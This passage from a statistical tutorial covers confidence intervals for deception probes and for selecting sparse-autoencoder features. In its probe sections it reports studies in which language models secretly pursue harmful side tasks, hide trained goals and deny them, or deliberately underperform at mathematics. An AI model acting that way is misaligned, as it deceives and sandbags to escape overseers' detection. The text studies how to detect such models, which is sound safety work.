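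These figures assume independent transcripts. If the 1,000 transcripts come from 50 templates, and false alarms within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the transcripts carry about as much information as 345 independent ones. The range for the tenth-highest score then widens to roughly 0.2% to 2.3%.

Mislabelled examples make the threshold too strict. If a share ε of the "honest" examples are really deceptive, and the probe catches them as often as other deceptive cases, then

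measured rate = (1 − ε) × true false-positive rate + ε × recall

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on 163,016 transcripts. Taking another language model's judgement as the truth, they estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.57% to 0.99%. At that error rate, about seven of the 1,000 examples labelled honest would be deceptive, and most of those seven would score in the top ten. A measured false-positive rate of 1% would correspond to a true rate of about 0.3%, and recall in the bell-curve example would fall from 95% to about 90%. The method in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) recovers some of the lost recall by adjusting the rank that sets the threshold to account for such errors.

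### When the probe misses nothing

Deceptive examples are usually scarcer than honest ones. Suppose the probe catches all 60 in the test set. If its true miss rate were p and the cases were independent, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − p)^60. This falls to 5% when p is 4.9%, so 4.9% is the upper 95% limit on the miss rate. For n cases without a miss, the limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. Sixty cases are therefore just enough to support "at least 95% recall". After a single miss, the researcher needs 93 cases to support the same claim. A probe that catches 57 of 60 has a recall of exactly 95%, but its Wilson interval runs from 86% to 98%.

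If the 60 cases are ten variations on each of six templates, the probe may catch or miss all ten variations of a template together. If it does, the researcher has only six independent results, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 39%. For real data, the upper limit usually lies between 4.9% and 39%, depending on how similar the results are within a template.

A bootstrap doesn't help when the test set has no misses. Every resample also has no misses, so the bootstrap interval for the miss rate runs from zero to zero.

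### Intervals for AUROC

Many papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks every pair correctly, 0.5 is chance level, and 0 means it ranks every pair backwards.

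The estimate is the share of deceptive–honest pairs in the test set that the probe ranks correctly. With 60 deceptive and 1,000 honest cases there are 60,000 pairs, but they aren't independent because each case appears in many of them. For deceptive case i, let aᵢ be the share of honest cases that score lower. For honest case j, let bⱼ be the share of deceptive cases that score higher. Then

SE² = Var(a)/n_deceptive + Var(b)/n_honest

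This is the DeLong formula. It shows why adding thousands of honest cases does little to narrow the confidence interval for an AUROC when there are only 60 deceptive cases. If several answers come from one question or template, the researcher should bootstrap whole questions or templates instead.

Both methods give an interval of zero width when the ranking is perfect. A simple alternative is to pair each deceptive case with a different honest one. These pairs are independent, and the probe ranks each correctly with probability equal to the AUROC. If it ranks all n pairs correctly, the lower 95% limit for the AUROC is 0.05^(1/n), or 0.95 for 60 pairs.

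Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.000, with an interval from 1.000 to 1.000, for a model trained to hide a particular goal. The test had 332 lies and 418 honest answers. The lower limit would be 0.991 if the ranking was perfect and the answers were independent, or 0.94 if the lies came from only 50 questions and all answers to a question scored alike.

### Retraining and cross-validation

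As with steering vectors, an interval can describe one probe or the procedure used to train it. For a published probe with fixed weights, held-out cases are enough to compute the interval. An interval for the training procedure also has to include the variation between probes trained on different examples. In a study of training-set size, Hollinsworth and colleagues drew up to ten random training sets at each size, and their intervals combine this variation with the variation between test cases. The intervals for their main results, which come from probes trained on the full dataset, reflect only the variation between test cases.

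Researchers with little data often use cross-validation, which trains a probe on all folds but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until each fold has been used for testing. With five folds, the resulting accuracies are dependent, because any two training sets share three-quarters of their examples and each fold's test cases help to train the other four probes. Dividing the standard deviation of the accuracies by √5, as if they came from five independent studies, therefore doesn't give a valid standard error.

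For n cases in K folds, the variance of the average error is

(1/n) · [a₁ + (n/K − 1)·a₂ + (n − n/K)·a₃]

where a₁ is the variance of one case's error, a₂ is the covariance between two cases in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance between two cases in different folds. *Cross-validation* (2021) explains that the usual interval assumes both covariances are zero, and that a single run of cross-validation cannot estimate all three terms. Very small correlations matter. With 1,000 cases, a correlation of 0.001 between every pair of errors doubles the variance.

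Sun and Tibshirani (2022), in *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation*, also note that intervals based on cross-validation can contain the true test error less often than their nominal level. They extend nested cross-validation, which estimates the error of the cross-validation estimate, to models of survival times. For a probe, a separate test set is simpler if there are enough cases.

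Cross-validated accuracy is an average over probes trained on different folds, which the developer will probably never deploy. The effect of steering directions relearned in each fold is a similar average, taken over the directions. Cross-fitting also rotates folds, but it estimates one fixed effect.

### Correcting for selective labelling and measured shifts

Orthogonal scores help when the labelled cases are not a random sample of the cases that matter. Suppose a log of 100,000 transcripts contains 1,000 deceptive ones, and the probe flags 800 of these along with 990 honest transcripts. Reviewers label everything the probe flagged and a random 2% of the rest. They find 800 deceptive transcripts among the flagged cases and, on average, 4 in the random sample. Recall among the labelled cases is 800/804, or 99.5%. But each transcript in the random sample represents 50 in the log, so the probe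 missed an estimated 200 deceptive transcripts, and its estimated recall is 80%.

The doubly robust estimate combines this weighting with a prediction. Let X be the recorded features of a transcript, including its probe score. Let L be 1 if reviewers labelled it and 0 otherwise, and let π(X) be the probability that they did. Let G be any yes-or-no quantity that depends on the label, such as whether the transcript is deceptive, and let h(X) be a prediction of G learned from the labelled cases. The estimated average of G over the whole log is

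μ̂(G) = (1/n) Σ [h(Xᵢ) + Lᵢ(Gᵢ − h(Xᵢ))/π(Xᵢ)]

Recall is μ̂(deceptive and flagged) divided by μ̂(deceptive), and the false-positive rate is μ̂(honest and flagged) divided by μ̂(honest). Let R̂ be the estimated recall, Aᵢ and Bᵢ the bracketed terms for its numerator and denominator, and B̄ the mean of the Bᵢ. The standard error of recall is the standard deviation of (Aᵢ − R̂Bᵢ)/B̄ divided by √n.

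This is the doubly robust score described earlier, with labelling in place of treatment, and cross-fitting works the same way. If the reviewers choose the sampling probabilities themselves, π is known exactly, as in a randomised experiment, so a poor prediction cannot bias the estimate.

Overlap here means that every kind of transcript has some chance of getting a label. If reviewers look only at flagged transcripts, π is zero for the rest, and no formula can recover the number of misses. A small π is valid but widens the interval. Finding 4 deceptive transcripts in the 2% sample is compatible with about 55 to 510 misses in the log, and so with a recall between 61% and 94%.

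The same approach works when the labelled test cases come from one population and the developer will use the probe on another. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows that test results mislead when features associated with the model's errors are more common in one population. Suppose a probe misses 2% of short deceptive transcripts and 20% of long ones. If 10% of the deceptive transcripts are long in the test data and 60% are long in use, the miss rate rises from 3.8% to 12.8%. The corrected estimate is

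μ̂(G) = (1/n_use) · [Σ_use h(Xᵢ) + Σ_test w(Xⱼ)(Gⱼ − h(Xⱼ))]

where w(X) is the odds that a transcript with features X in the pooled data comes from use rather than from the test. *Doubly Robust Augmented Model Accuracy Transfer Inference with High Dimensional Features* (2022) extends this idea to AUROC in a population without labels, and needs only one of the weights and the prediction to be right. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives cross-fitted estimates of recall, false-positive rate and AUROC. It adds a third term for error in the learned decision rule, which a researcher would leave out if the claim is about one fixed probe.

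The correction works only if every kind of transcript that occurs in use also occurs in the test data. For example, a benchmark without long transcripts cannot support an estimate for long ones. Transcripts with the same recorded features X must also have the same chance of being deceptive in the test data as in use, and the same chance of being both deceptive and flagged. A new kind of lie can break this second condition without changing any recorded feature.

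A threshold can fail badly in a new setting even when sampling error is small. Hollinsworth and colleagues set one threshold at the 95th percentile of 2,500 held-out honest examples. Sampling error alone would put its true false-positive rate between about 4.2% and 5.9%. They applied it to a task in which a hint leads the model to change an answer it believes. Their most flexible probe had a false-positive rate of 0% to 7% on the larger models. On the smallest model in each of two families, two of the four probe types flagged 20% to 97% of honest answers.

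Even if a probe's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, a smaller share of its alarms may be real in use than in a balanced test. If one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate raises about ten false alarms for every real one. As the false-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 1.7%, the share of alarms that are real falls from 16% to 5%.

### Strong detection, and what its intervals cover

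Hollinsworth and colleagues give the best recent evidence that probes can detect deceptive behaviour outside their training data. They tested probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and computer tasks in which an agent secretly pursues a harmful side task. They ran each of nine models through 14 scenarios, with 25 honest runs and 25 side-task runs per scenario. After every step, they applied the probe to the model's activations on a follow-up question about whether it had done anything the user did not ask for. They labelled every step from the start of the side task onward as positive.

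The strongest probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, but the highest recall at a 1% false-positive rate for a probe on any of the nine models was 75.2%, far below 95%. The best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 73.0% of the positive steps at a 1% false-positive rate, 83.3% at 2% and 93.6% at 5%. The researchers set these thresholds on the same negative steps they used to count false positives, so the 1% rate again holds by construction.

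A probe could not have scored well just by detecting the system prompt that mentioned the side task. Only the side-task runs had that prompt, but their steps before the side task began counted as negatives. For the largest Qwen model, these steps made up 5,875 of the 16,896 negatives, so a probe that detected only the prompt would have a false-positive rate of 35%.

The researchers computed their intervals by resampling whole runs, which accounts for the similarity between steps in a run. The intervals therefore apply to new runs of the same 14 scenarios. For new scenarios, the sample size is 14, and even a probe that succeeded in all 14 could fail in up to 19% of others. The 14 also weren't a random sample. The researchers excluded the benchmark's other 12 scenarios, mainly because they were hard to label step by step. Label errors add uncertainty about where each side task began. When the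 judge also had access to the agent's reasoning, its labels matched the originals on 97.3% of steps, compared with 98.6% when it repeated the labeling unchanged.

In another test, eight models trained to hide a goal denied having it. Here the researchers resampled whole questions to compute the intervals. Four of the models had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.935, with overlapping intervals, but some of the other differences were too large to be sampling error. The AUROC was 0.997 (0.992 to 1.000) for a model that secretly promoted a cloud provider, 0.806 (0.732 to 0.873) for one with a hidden goal about gender, and 0.626 (0.542 to 0.706) for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. The last model's AUROC rose to 0.927 (0.890 to 0.957) when the conversation already contained an example of its hidden behaviour. The researchers suggest that without such an example the model may not have believed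 it had the goal, in which case some of its denials were wrongly labelled as lies.

A third test used false answers to politically sensitive questions. On the Kimi K3 model, two probes flagged every deceptive answer and no honest ones at a threshold set on other data. If this included 100 independent honest answers, the upper limit on the false-positive rate would be 3%. But the honest answers came from only 2 to 22 questions, depending on the model. The researchers warn that their intervals are too narrow because they resample individual answers. If a probe always classified answers to the same question the same way, the limit would be 13% with 22 questions and 78% with two.

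### When the probe reads something else

All these intervals describe how well the probe's score agrees with a label. If a second concept matches that label in every labelled case, the same estimate and interval apply to that concept.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so training a probe on either label gives the same probe. With a rival, they are always opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

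In one experiment, reinforcement learning produced a Gemma-2-9B model that lied on every rival trial. Probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across three training seeds. A confidence interval for the mean would also be narrow, from 0 to about 0.02. Probes trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so a reader who saw only the first result could easily and wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

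For the doubly robust estimate, this is a complete failure of overlap. The truth and the prescribed answer match in every ally trial, so reweighting those trials cannot show which one the probe detects. Adding rival trials with truth labels fixes this, but a developer whose model has never been caught lying may not have any. The comparison is limited because the probes trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so these probes may have detected a copy of it that the model retained.

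The same ambiguity can make retraining the largest source of uncertainty. Jayabahu gave a Llama-3.1-8B model 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. Probes retrained on each version's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single frozen probe, trained on another version of the instruction, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. For one version, the retrained and frozen probes both had perfect accuracy on held-out ally trials, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986. Each test had about 150 rival trials, so sampling error was only about ±0.05.

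von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found similar problems in probes from earlier work. They had three models answer 1,486 factual questions, once as a normal assistant and once as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther. In this first test, the system prompt alone revealed which answers were false. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that it no longer revealed the label. In a separate test of 400 arithmetic answers, every true answer broke a formatting rule and every false one obeyed it. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

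| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Obedient answers false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The new probe, with added cases where the prompt demands a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

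These are point estimates, but if the answers were independent, sampling error on the formatting test would be only about 0.04 either way for an AUROC of 0.141, so chance would not explain the low values. Those probes mostly ranked answers by whether they followed instructions.

The new probe averaged 0.976 across 15 characters. Treating the characters as the sample gives a 95% interval of about 0.957 to 0.995 for that average. The lowest values were 0.892 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books and 0.894 for a citizen of the Star Trek universe. The probe's perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to remove the confounders they tested. They expect other confounders to remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their confounder tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's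 prompt.

Whether this counts as failure depends partly on the definition of a lie. They define a lie as contradicting what the default assistant believes. Someone who doesn't regard role-play as lying might prefer a probe that tracks the character's beliefs, but would still not want one that tracks formatting rules.

### One interval for each kind of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested one standard probe on Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers. Its AUROC ranged from 0.374, for lies under pressure about well-known facts, to 0.984, for a game in which the model persuades a user of something false. The dataset of lies under pressure has 84 honest and 125 deceptive answers. If these are independent, the confidence interval for 0.374 is roughly 0.30 to 0.45, so sampling error explains little of the range.

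The average AUROC over the ten datasets was 0.689, with a standard deviation of 0.165. If the datasets were a random sample of kinds of deception, the 95% interval for the average would run from 0.57 to 0.81, and the AUROC on one new kind of deception could be from about 0.3 to 1. Even these ranges are optimistic, because five of the ten datasets come from the same benchmark.

Matching the probe to the kind of deception improves detection. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on 16 pairs of instructions, each describing one kind of deception, such as concealment or an overt lie. Using the best probe for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but that figure is inflated because they chose and scored each probe on the same dataset. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

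Probes trained and tested on the same dataset did far better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Each test set was a fifth of its dataset, or 11 answers for the smallest. Those 11 answers make only five independent pairs, so even a perfect ranking is compatible with a true AUROC as low as 0.55.

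## Choosing among many features, layers and directions without false findings

Every interval so far assumes that the researcher chose the vector, layer or probe before looking at the data used to compute the interval. But many studies start with a search. For example, a researcher might steer with 100 SAE features and report the one that raises compliance most.

Suppose none of the 100 features has any effect and the estimates are independent. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.5 on average, so the largest estimate is typically about 2.5 standard errors above zero. With the politeness study's standard error of 2.6 points, the researcher would typically report a gain of about 6.5 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 11.6. The interval for the largest estimate contains the true value of zero only if all 100 estimates are below 1.96 standard errors,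 which has a probability of 0.975^100, or 8%. More prompts would shrink the standard error, but this probability would stay at 8%.

Candidates tested on the same prompts usually have correlated errors, which makes the problem milder. If the correlation between every pair is 0.5, the winning estimate is on average 1.8 standard errors above zero.

Selection also exaggerates real effects, which Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) call the winner's curse in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*. If the true effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation equal to the standard error, the selected effect is on average half as large as its estimate.

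### Selecting on one part of the data and estimating on another

The simplest remedy is to choose the feature on one set of prompts and estimate its effect on another. The noise in the second set is independent of the choice, so the ordinary interval is valid for the chosen feature. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) splits its data into 60% for training SAEs, 20% for assigning a concept to each feature and 20% for testing the features by ablation.

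Splitting leaves only 200 of the 400 prompts for estimation, so the interval extends about 7 points on either side instead of 5. The researcher could instead keep all 400 and use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error probability by the number of candidates. For 100 candidates, each interval then extends 3.48 standard errors, or about 9 points, on either side. The probability that all 100 intervals contain their true values is at least 95%, so the selected candidate's interval is valid, although its centre is still too high. An even split gives the narrower interval when there are nine or more candidates.

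Cross-fitting doesn't solve this problem, even though it also splits the data. Suppose the researcher uses double machine learning to estimate the effects of 100 concepts in chat logs. Cross-fitting ensures that no request helps to train the models that predict its own compliance and concept scores. But every request contributes its residuals to all 100 estimates, and the researcher chooses a concept by comparing those estimates. Even with perfect nuisance functions, each estimate contains sampling noise, and the chosen concept tends to be one whose effect was exaggerated by that noise.

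The researcher therefore has to choose the concept without looking at the data used to estimate its effect. The simplest way is to estimate the effect on a separate test set, because rotating the folds could again average several effects. Intervals that stay valid under repeated checking, such as Asiaee's, don't solve this problem, because each covers a single effect and doesn't account for picking the best of many.

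### Finding sentiment in a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity predicted the emotional content, because it didn't correct for the number of places tested.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with a BERT language model with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components of these averages correlated with the review's sentiment, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation.

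The two findings probably have different causes. When a researcher tests many components, some correlations will arise by chance, as with the salmon. Chance is a less likely explanation for the probe's result, because cross-validation tests the probe on new sentences. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so the average activation retains information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "awful" predict sentiment. The probe can therefore use real information about the text even though the network has learned nothing.

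To separate what training adds, Méloux and colleagues propose a test against random networks:

1. Compute a statistic for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Make B copies with random weights and repeat the whole analysis on each, including training the probe.
3. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

They applied the test to three probing tasks, with 20 random networks for each. On sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none differed significantly from those on the random networks, although the gap grew in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained significant against the random networks, and the effect sizes were much smaller than against a simple baseline.

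The third task used Pythia-160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The random networks kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and randomised only the later weights. The embeddings alone beat guessing, with a standardised effect size of about 100. By the final layers, the trained model also beat the random networks, with an effect size of about 25. Training had therefore added spatial information beyond what was in the embeddings.

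With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the 5% level only if it beats all 20. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that training added nothing. With a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, no layer could pass with fewer than 239 random networks.

### What a random network can rule out

If a probe does clearly better on a trained network than on random ones, the architecture and the probe's flexibility cannot explain the whole result. But the probe may still detect a different concept, such as length, and the model may not use what the probe detects.

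Failing the test doesn't rule out that the model uses the concept. For example, the words in a review indicate its sentiment, so a probe may recover sentiment equally well from a trained model and a random network, even if the trained model uses that information.

The conclusion also depends on what the researcher randomises. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the later layers tests what those layers add, while randomising the embeddings too tests what training adds overall. Shuffling the sentiment labels tests only whether the activations and labels are associated. The random BERT could pass that test because its activations carry information about sentiment. Méloux and colleagues call removing dead-salmon results a very low bar.

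*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measures how much can remain uncertain after a method rejects every null. The study trained SAEs at two layers in each of two Pythia models and labelled each feature with the next token most over-represented when the feature was active. A feature passed if that token was then more than four times as common as usual. None of the 16 null features, which included random directions and scrambled features, passed.

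It then ablated the most strongly associated features on separate data. Ablation counted as support if it harmed predictions of the feature's token significantly more than other predictions. It supported 45% of 405 features (95% interval 29% to 58%), compared with 0.5% of control features matched for activity. The association was informative, but more than half the features that passed had no support from ablation, though some may have had effects too small for the test to detect.

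### Controlling errors over thousands of features

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features. If a researcher tests 24,576 features at the 5% level and none has a real association, about 1,229 will pass the test by chance. Such searches commonly use one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of reporting at least one false finding. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings in the reported list, where the share is zero if the list is empty.

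In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for features that distinguished GPT-2 small's failures from its successes on 300 prompts, each asking who receives an object. They controlled the family-wise error rate with Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with α/m for m tests, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Of 24,576 features, 146 passed.

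The top-ranked feature was labelled "cryptographic keys". It was almost inactive unless the object was "the keys", and the model failed on 93% of those prompts compared with 7.5% of the rest. This suggested that the feature was causing the failures. But ablating it on the 45 prompts about keys reduced the number of correct answers from three to two. When the researchers repeated the search on prompts generated with five random seeds, prompts about keys always had a high failure rate, but this feature ranked first only once.

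Holm's method limits false findings of association, but it cannot show that a feature causes failures. It also requires valid p-values, and these were computed as if the prompts were independent, although the prompts contained only eight different objects. If the variation comes from the object, the study has eight clusters, and correcting for the number of features doesn't account for that clustering.

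The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR at a chosen level q:

1. Compute a p-value for each of the m features and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Report the first k features.

If we test m features at a p-value cut-off c, at most about mc features with no effect will pass by chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule chooses c so that mc is no more than a share q of the k features reported. With 24,576 features tested, 100 reported and q = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.0004, which is 200 times the Bonferroni cut-off at the 5% level.

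Burns and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for independent tests and for a large class of positively dependent ones. For arbitrary dependence, they suggest the Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 24,576 features that sum is about 10.7, which makes each cut-off about 10.7 times smaller.

Whether the findings are associations or effects depends on what the p-values test. Guo and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg to select features by association, while *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applied it to ablation results.

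The FDR guarantee applies to the whole list, averaged over repeated studies. If a researcher reports 100 features but discusses only the five with the most appealing interpretations, the share of false findings among those five could be much higher than the nominal FDR level. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose Holm for a related reason, since they planned to interpret each feature by hand.

### Knockoffs: comparing each feature with a synthetic copy

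Neighbouring SAE features often carry the same information, so a feature can correlate with sentiment merely because a related one does. Model-X knockoffs test whether a feature adds information about the outcome beyond the other features. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences that people had labelled positive or negative:

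1. From 32,768 SAE features, keep the 512 with the highest average activation.
2. Give each feature a synthetic copy, or knockoff, with the same correlations to the other features. Generate the copies without looking at the labels.
3. Fit one sparse logistic regression that predicts the label from all 1,024 originals and copies.
4. For each feature, compute W, the absolute coefficient of the original minus that of the copy.
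5. Find the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

6. Report the features with W ≥ t.

If a feature adds nothing, it is interchangeable with its copy, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates the number of false findings among the large positive ones.

At q = 0.1, the procedure selected 129 of the 512 features. This setting limits the share of false selections to 10% on average over repeated studies, so the share in a particular list can be higher. Enkhbayar suggests reporting that at most 10% of the 129 are false, which is stronger than what the procedure guarantees. Enkhbayar also describes the other 75% of features as noise, but an informative feature can miss the threshold because it shares its information with another feature or because the sample is too small.

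Knockoffs allow any dependence between features, but the researcher must know the features' joint distribution well enough to make valid copies. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution. One of the selected features was zero on 95% of sentences, whereas a normal copy is almost never exactly zero. Such a feature isn't interchangeable with its copy even if it adds nothing to the prediction, so the guarantee is only approximate at best. The study used one random seed and had no test with known true features, so its actual error rate is unknown.

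The findings are also associations with human labels rather than effects on the model, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. Replacing the labels with the model's own output wouldn't fix this. Burns and colleagues point out that a neural network's output is a deterministic function of all its inputs, so changing any input changes the output at least slightly. The hypothesis that a feature adds nothing would then be false for every feature, so rejecting it would be uninformative.

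### Betting on ablations

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* tests each feature's causal effect by running prompts with and without ablating the feature. It uses e-values, which are nonnegative numbers. If the null hypothesis is true, an e-value's expected value is at most 1, so the chance that it reaches 1/α is at most α. The imaginary gambler's money in Asiaee's betting intervals is an example of an e-value.

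*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes how to build e-values by betting. For an ablation test, let d be the drop in a performance score on one prompt, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The null hypothesis is that the average drop is zero or less. A simple version of the whole procedure is:

1. Start each feature with one dollar.
2. After each new prompt, multiply the feature's money by 1 + λd, where λ is a stake between 0 and 1 fixed before seeing the result.
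3. Stop at any time and sort the m features by their money, from most to least.
4. Find the largest k for which the k-th feature has at least m/(kα) dollars, and report the first k features.

The last two steps are the e-BH procedure. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) explains that it controls the FDR under any dependence between the e-values and at any stopping time. This is useful for ablations because researchers normally test every feature on the same prompts, which can make the e-values dependent. The candidates must still come from other data.

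Khera tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small on the same object-recipient task and found six at α = 0.05. Under the e-BH rule, each of the six needed an e-value of at least 89/(6 × 0.05), or about 297. With a betting fraction of λ = 0.5 and a steady drop of 0.3 per prompt, a feature would reach that threshold after 41 prompts. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task, which is encouraging but isn't independent proof. In a synthetic task with known answers, the method reported no false features over ten seeds and found strong effects more often than weak ones.

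Knockoffs found no features in the same GPT-2 data. This may be only weak evidence about the features, because the "1 +" in the knockoff threshold means the list must contain at least 1/q features or be empty. At q = 0.05 the minimum is 20, so six real features alone could never produce a non-empty list. The two methods also measure different things, since knockoffs test whether a feature adds information and Khera tests whether removing it does harm.

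Ablation tests can miss a feature if another part of the model can compensate for its removal. They can also report trivial effects, because few ablations have an average effect of exactly zero and a large enough sample will detect even a tiny effect. To exclude trivial effects, the researcher can fix a minimum effect δ in advance and bet on d − δ, with a stake small enough that the balance never becomes negative.

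### When one effect spreads over many features

Suppose a researcher randomly makes requests polite or curt and checks which SAE features change in the model's answers. Because the assignment is random, any systematic differences are effects of politeness. But if politeness mainly makes the answers warmer, features for gratitude, length and punctuation may also shift slightly because the SAE hasn't separated these concepts cleanly.

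*Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025) proves that more data makes this problem worse. An affected feature's test statistic grows with √n, while the Bonferroni cut-off doesn't depend on the sample size. With 4,608 features, the cut-off is 4.4 standard errors. If politeness shifts a secondary feature by a tenth of a standard deviation, its expected test statistic is only 1 with 400 requests but 7 with 20,000. With enough data, every feature with a slight shift becomes significant. These effects are real, so an error-rate correction doesn't remove them, but they make the main finding hard to pick out among near-duplicates.

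Their method, Neural Effect Search, looks for one representative feature per effect:

1. Test every feature for a difference between the treated and control groups, with a Bonferroni correction.
2. Keep the significant feature with the largest difference.
3. Divide the cases into groups with similar values of the features kept so far, such as above and below the median.
4. Retest the remaining features within these groups and average the differences.
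5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no feature is significant.

A test of Neural Effect Search used face photographs with two simulated treatment effects. As the sample or the effects grew, every method found both effects, but ordinary tests, Bonferroni and FDR control also listed more and more related features. Neural Effect Search's list stayed much closer to the two correct features. It had no advantage with samples of about 30 or very weak effects.

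In a real experiment on ants, the method searched 4,608 features of 44 videos and returned two. One tracked grooming, which earlier studies had already linked to the treatment. The other tracked a black mark in the background that appeared only in videos from one treatment group. The researchers had dropped the Bonferroni correction because the sample was small. Without it, testing 4,608 features at the 5% level would flag about 230 in the first round even if none had a real effect.

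The main guarantee is that the method finds the right features as the sample grows without limit, not that it keeps a stated error rate in a finite sample. This guarantee assumes that each effect has its own main feature. It also assumes that grouping by features the treatment has already changed creates little of the kind of bias that controlling for the length of polite requests can cause. Mencattini and colleagues recommend using the method to suggest hypotheses that researchers may have missed, and then running a conventional study.

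### From a list of features to intervals

| Procedure | What it promises | Dependence it allows | What a finding means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni or Holm | Probability of any false finding at most α | Any | Association or effect, depending on the test |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Expected share of false findings at most q | Independent or certain positive dependence | Association or effect, depending on the test |
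| Benjamini–Yekutieli | Expected share at most q | Any | Association or effect, depending on the test |
| Knockoffs | Expected share at most q, if the copies are valid | Any between features, but their distribution must be known | Association with the outcome, given the other features |
| e-BH with paired ablations | Expected share at most α, at any stopping time | Any between features | Effect of ablating the feature |
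| Neural Effect Search | The right features in a large enough sample | Overlapping effects, if each has its own main feature | Effect of a randomised treatment on the feature |

Each of these procedures produces a list of features whose estimated effects are still subject to the winner's curse, so the researcher should measure those effects again on new prompts. If the list has six features, and each interval extends 2.64 standard errors on either side of the new estimate, all six intervals will contain the true effects with at least 95% probability, however many features the original search covered.

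## Checking that the intervals cover the truth, and reporting them

A researcher cannot tell from one study whether its interval contains the true effect, but they can run the same procedure on many datasets where they set the effect themselves and count how often the interval contains it.

### Running a coverage test

For the chat logs, a coverage test keeps the real requests and activations and replaces only the outcomes:

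1. Gather a large pool of real requests, with human labels for politeness and for other features such as topic and difficulty.
2. Write a formula that generates the outcome from those labels, such as 0.2 × politeness, plus an effect of topic and difficulty, plus random noise. The true effect is then 0.2.
3. Draw new polite and curt pairs and a new sample of requests, and generate new outcomes. If requests come in clusters, draw whole clusters.
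4. Rerun the whole pipeline, which means learning the direction, choosing the layer, fitting the nuisance functions and computing the interval.
5. Record whether the interval contains the truth, and go back to step 3.

If the true coverage is 95%, the share of intervals that contain the truth in 1,000 repetitions has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. An observed share from about 93.6% to 96.4% is therefore consistent with a valid interval. With 100 repetitions, the standard error is 2.2 points.

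Researchers are most likely to skimp on step 4, because relearning the direction takes time. But a test that reuses one direction cannot detect errors from the choice of pairs.

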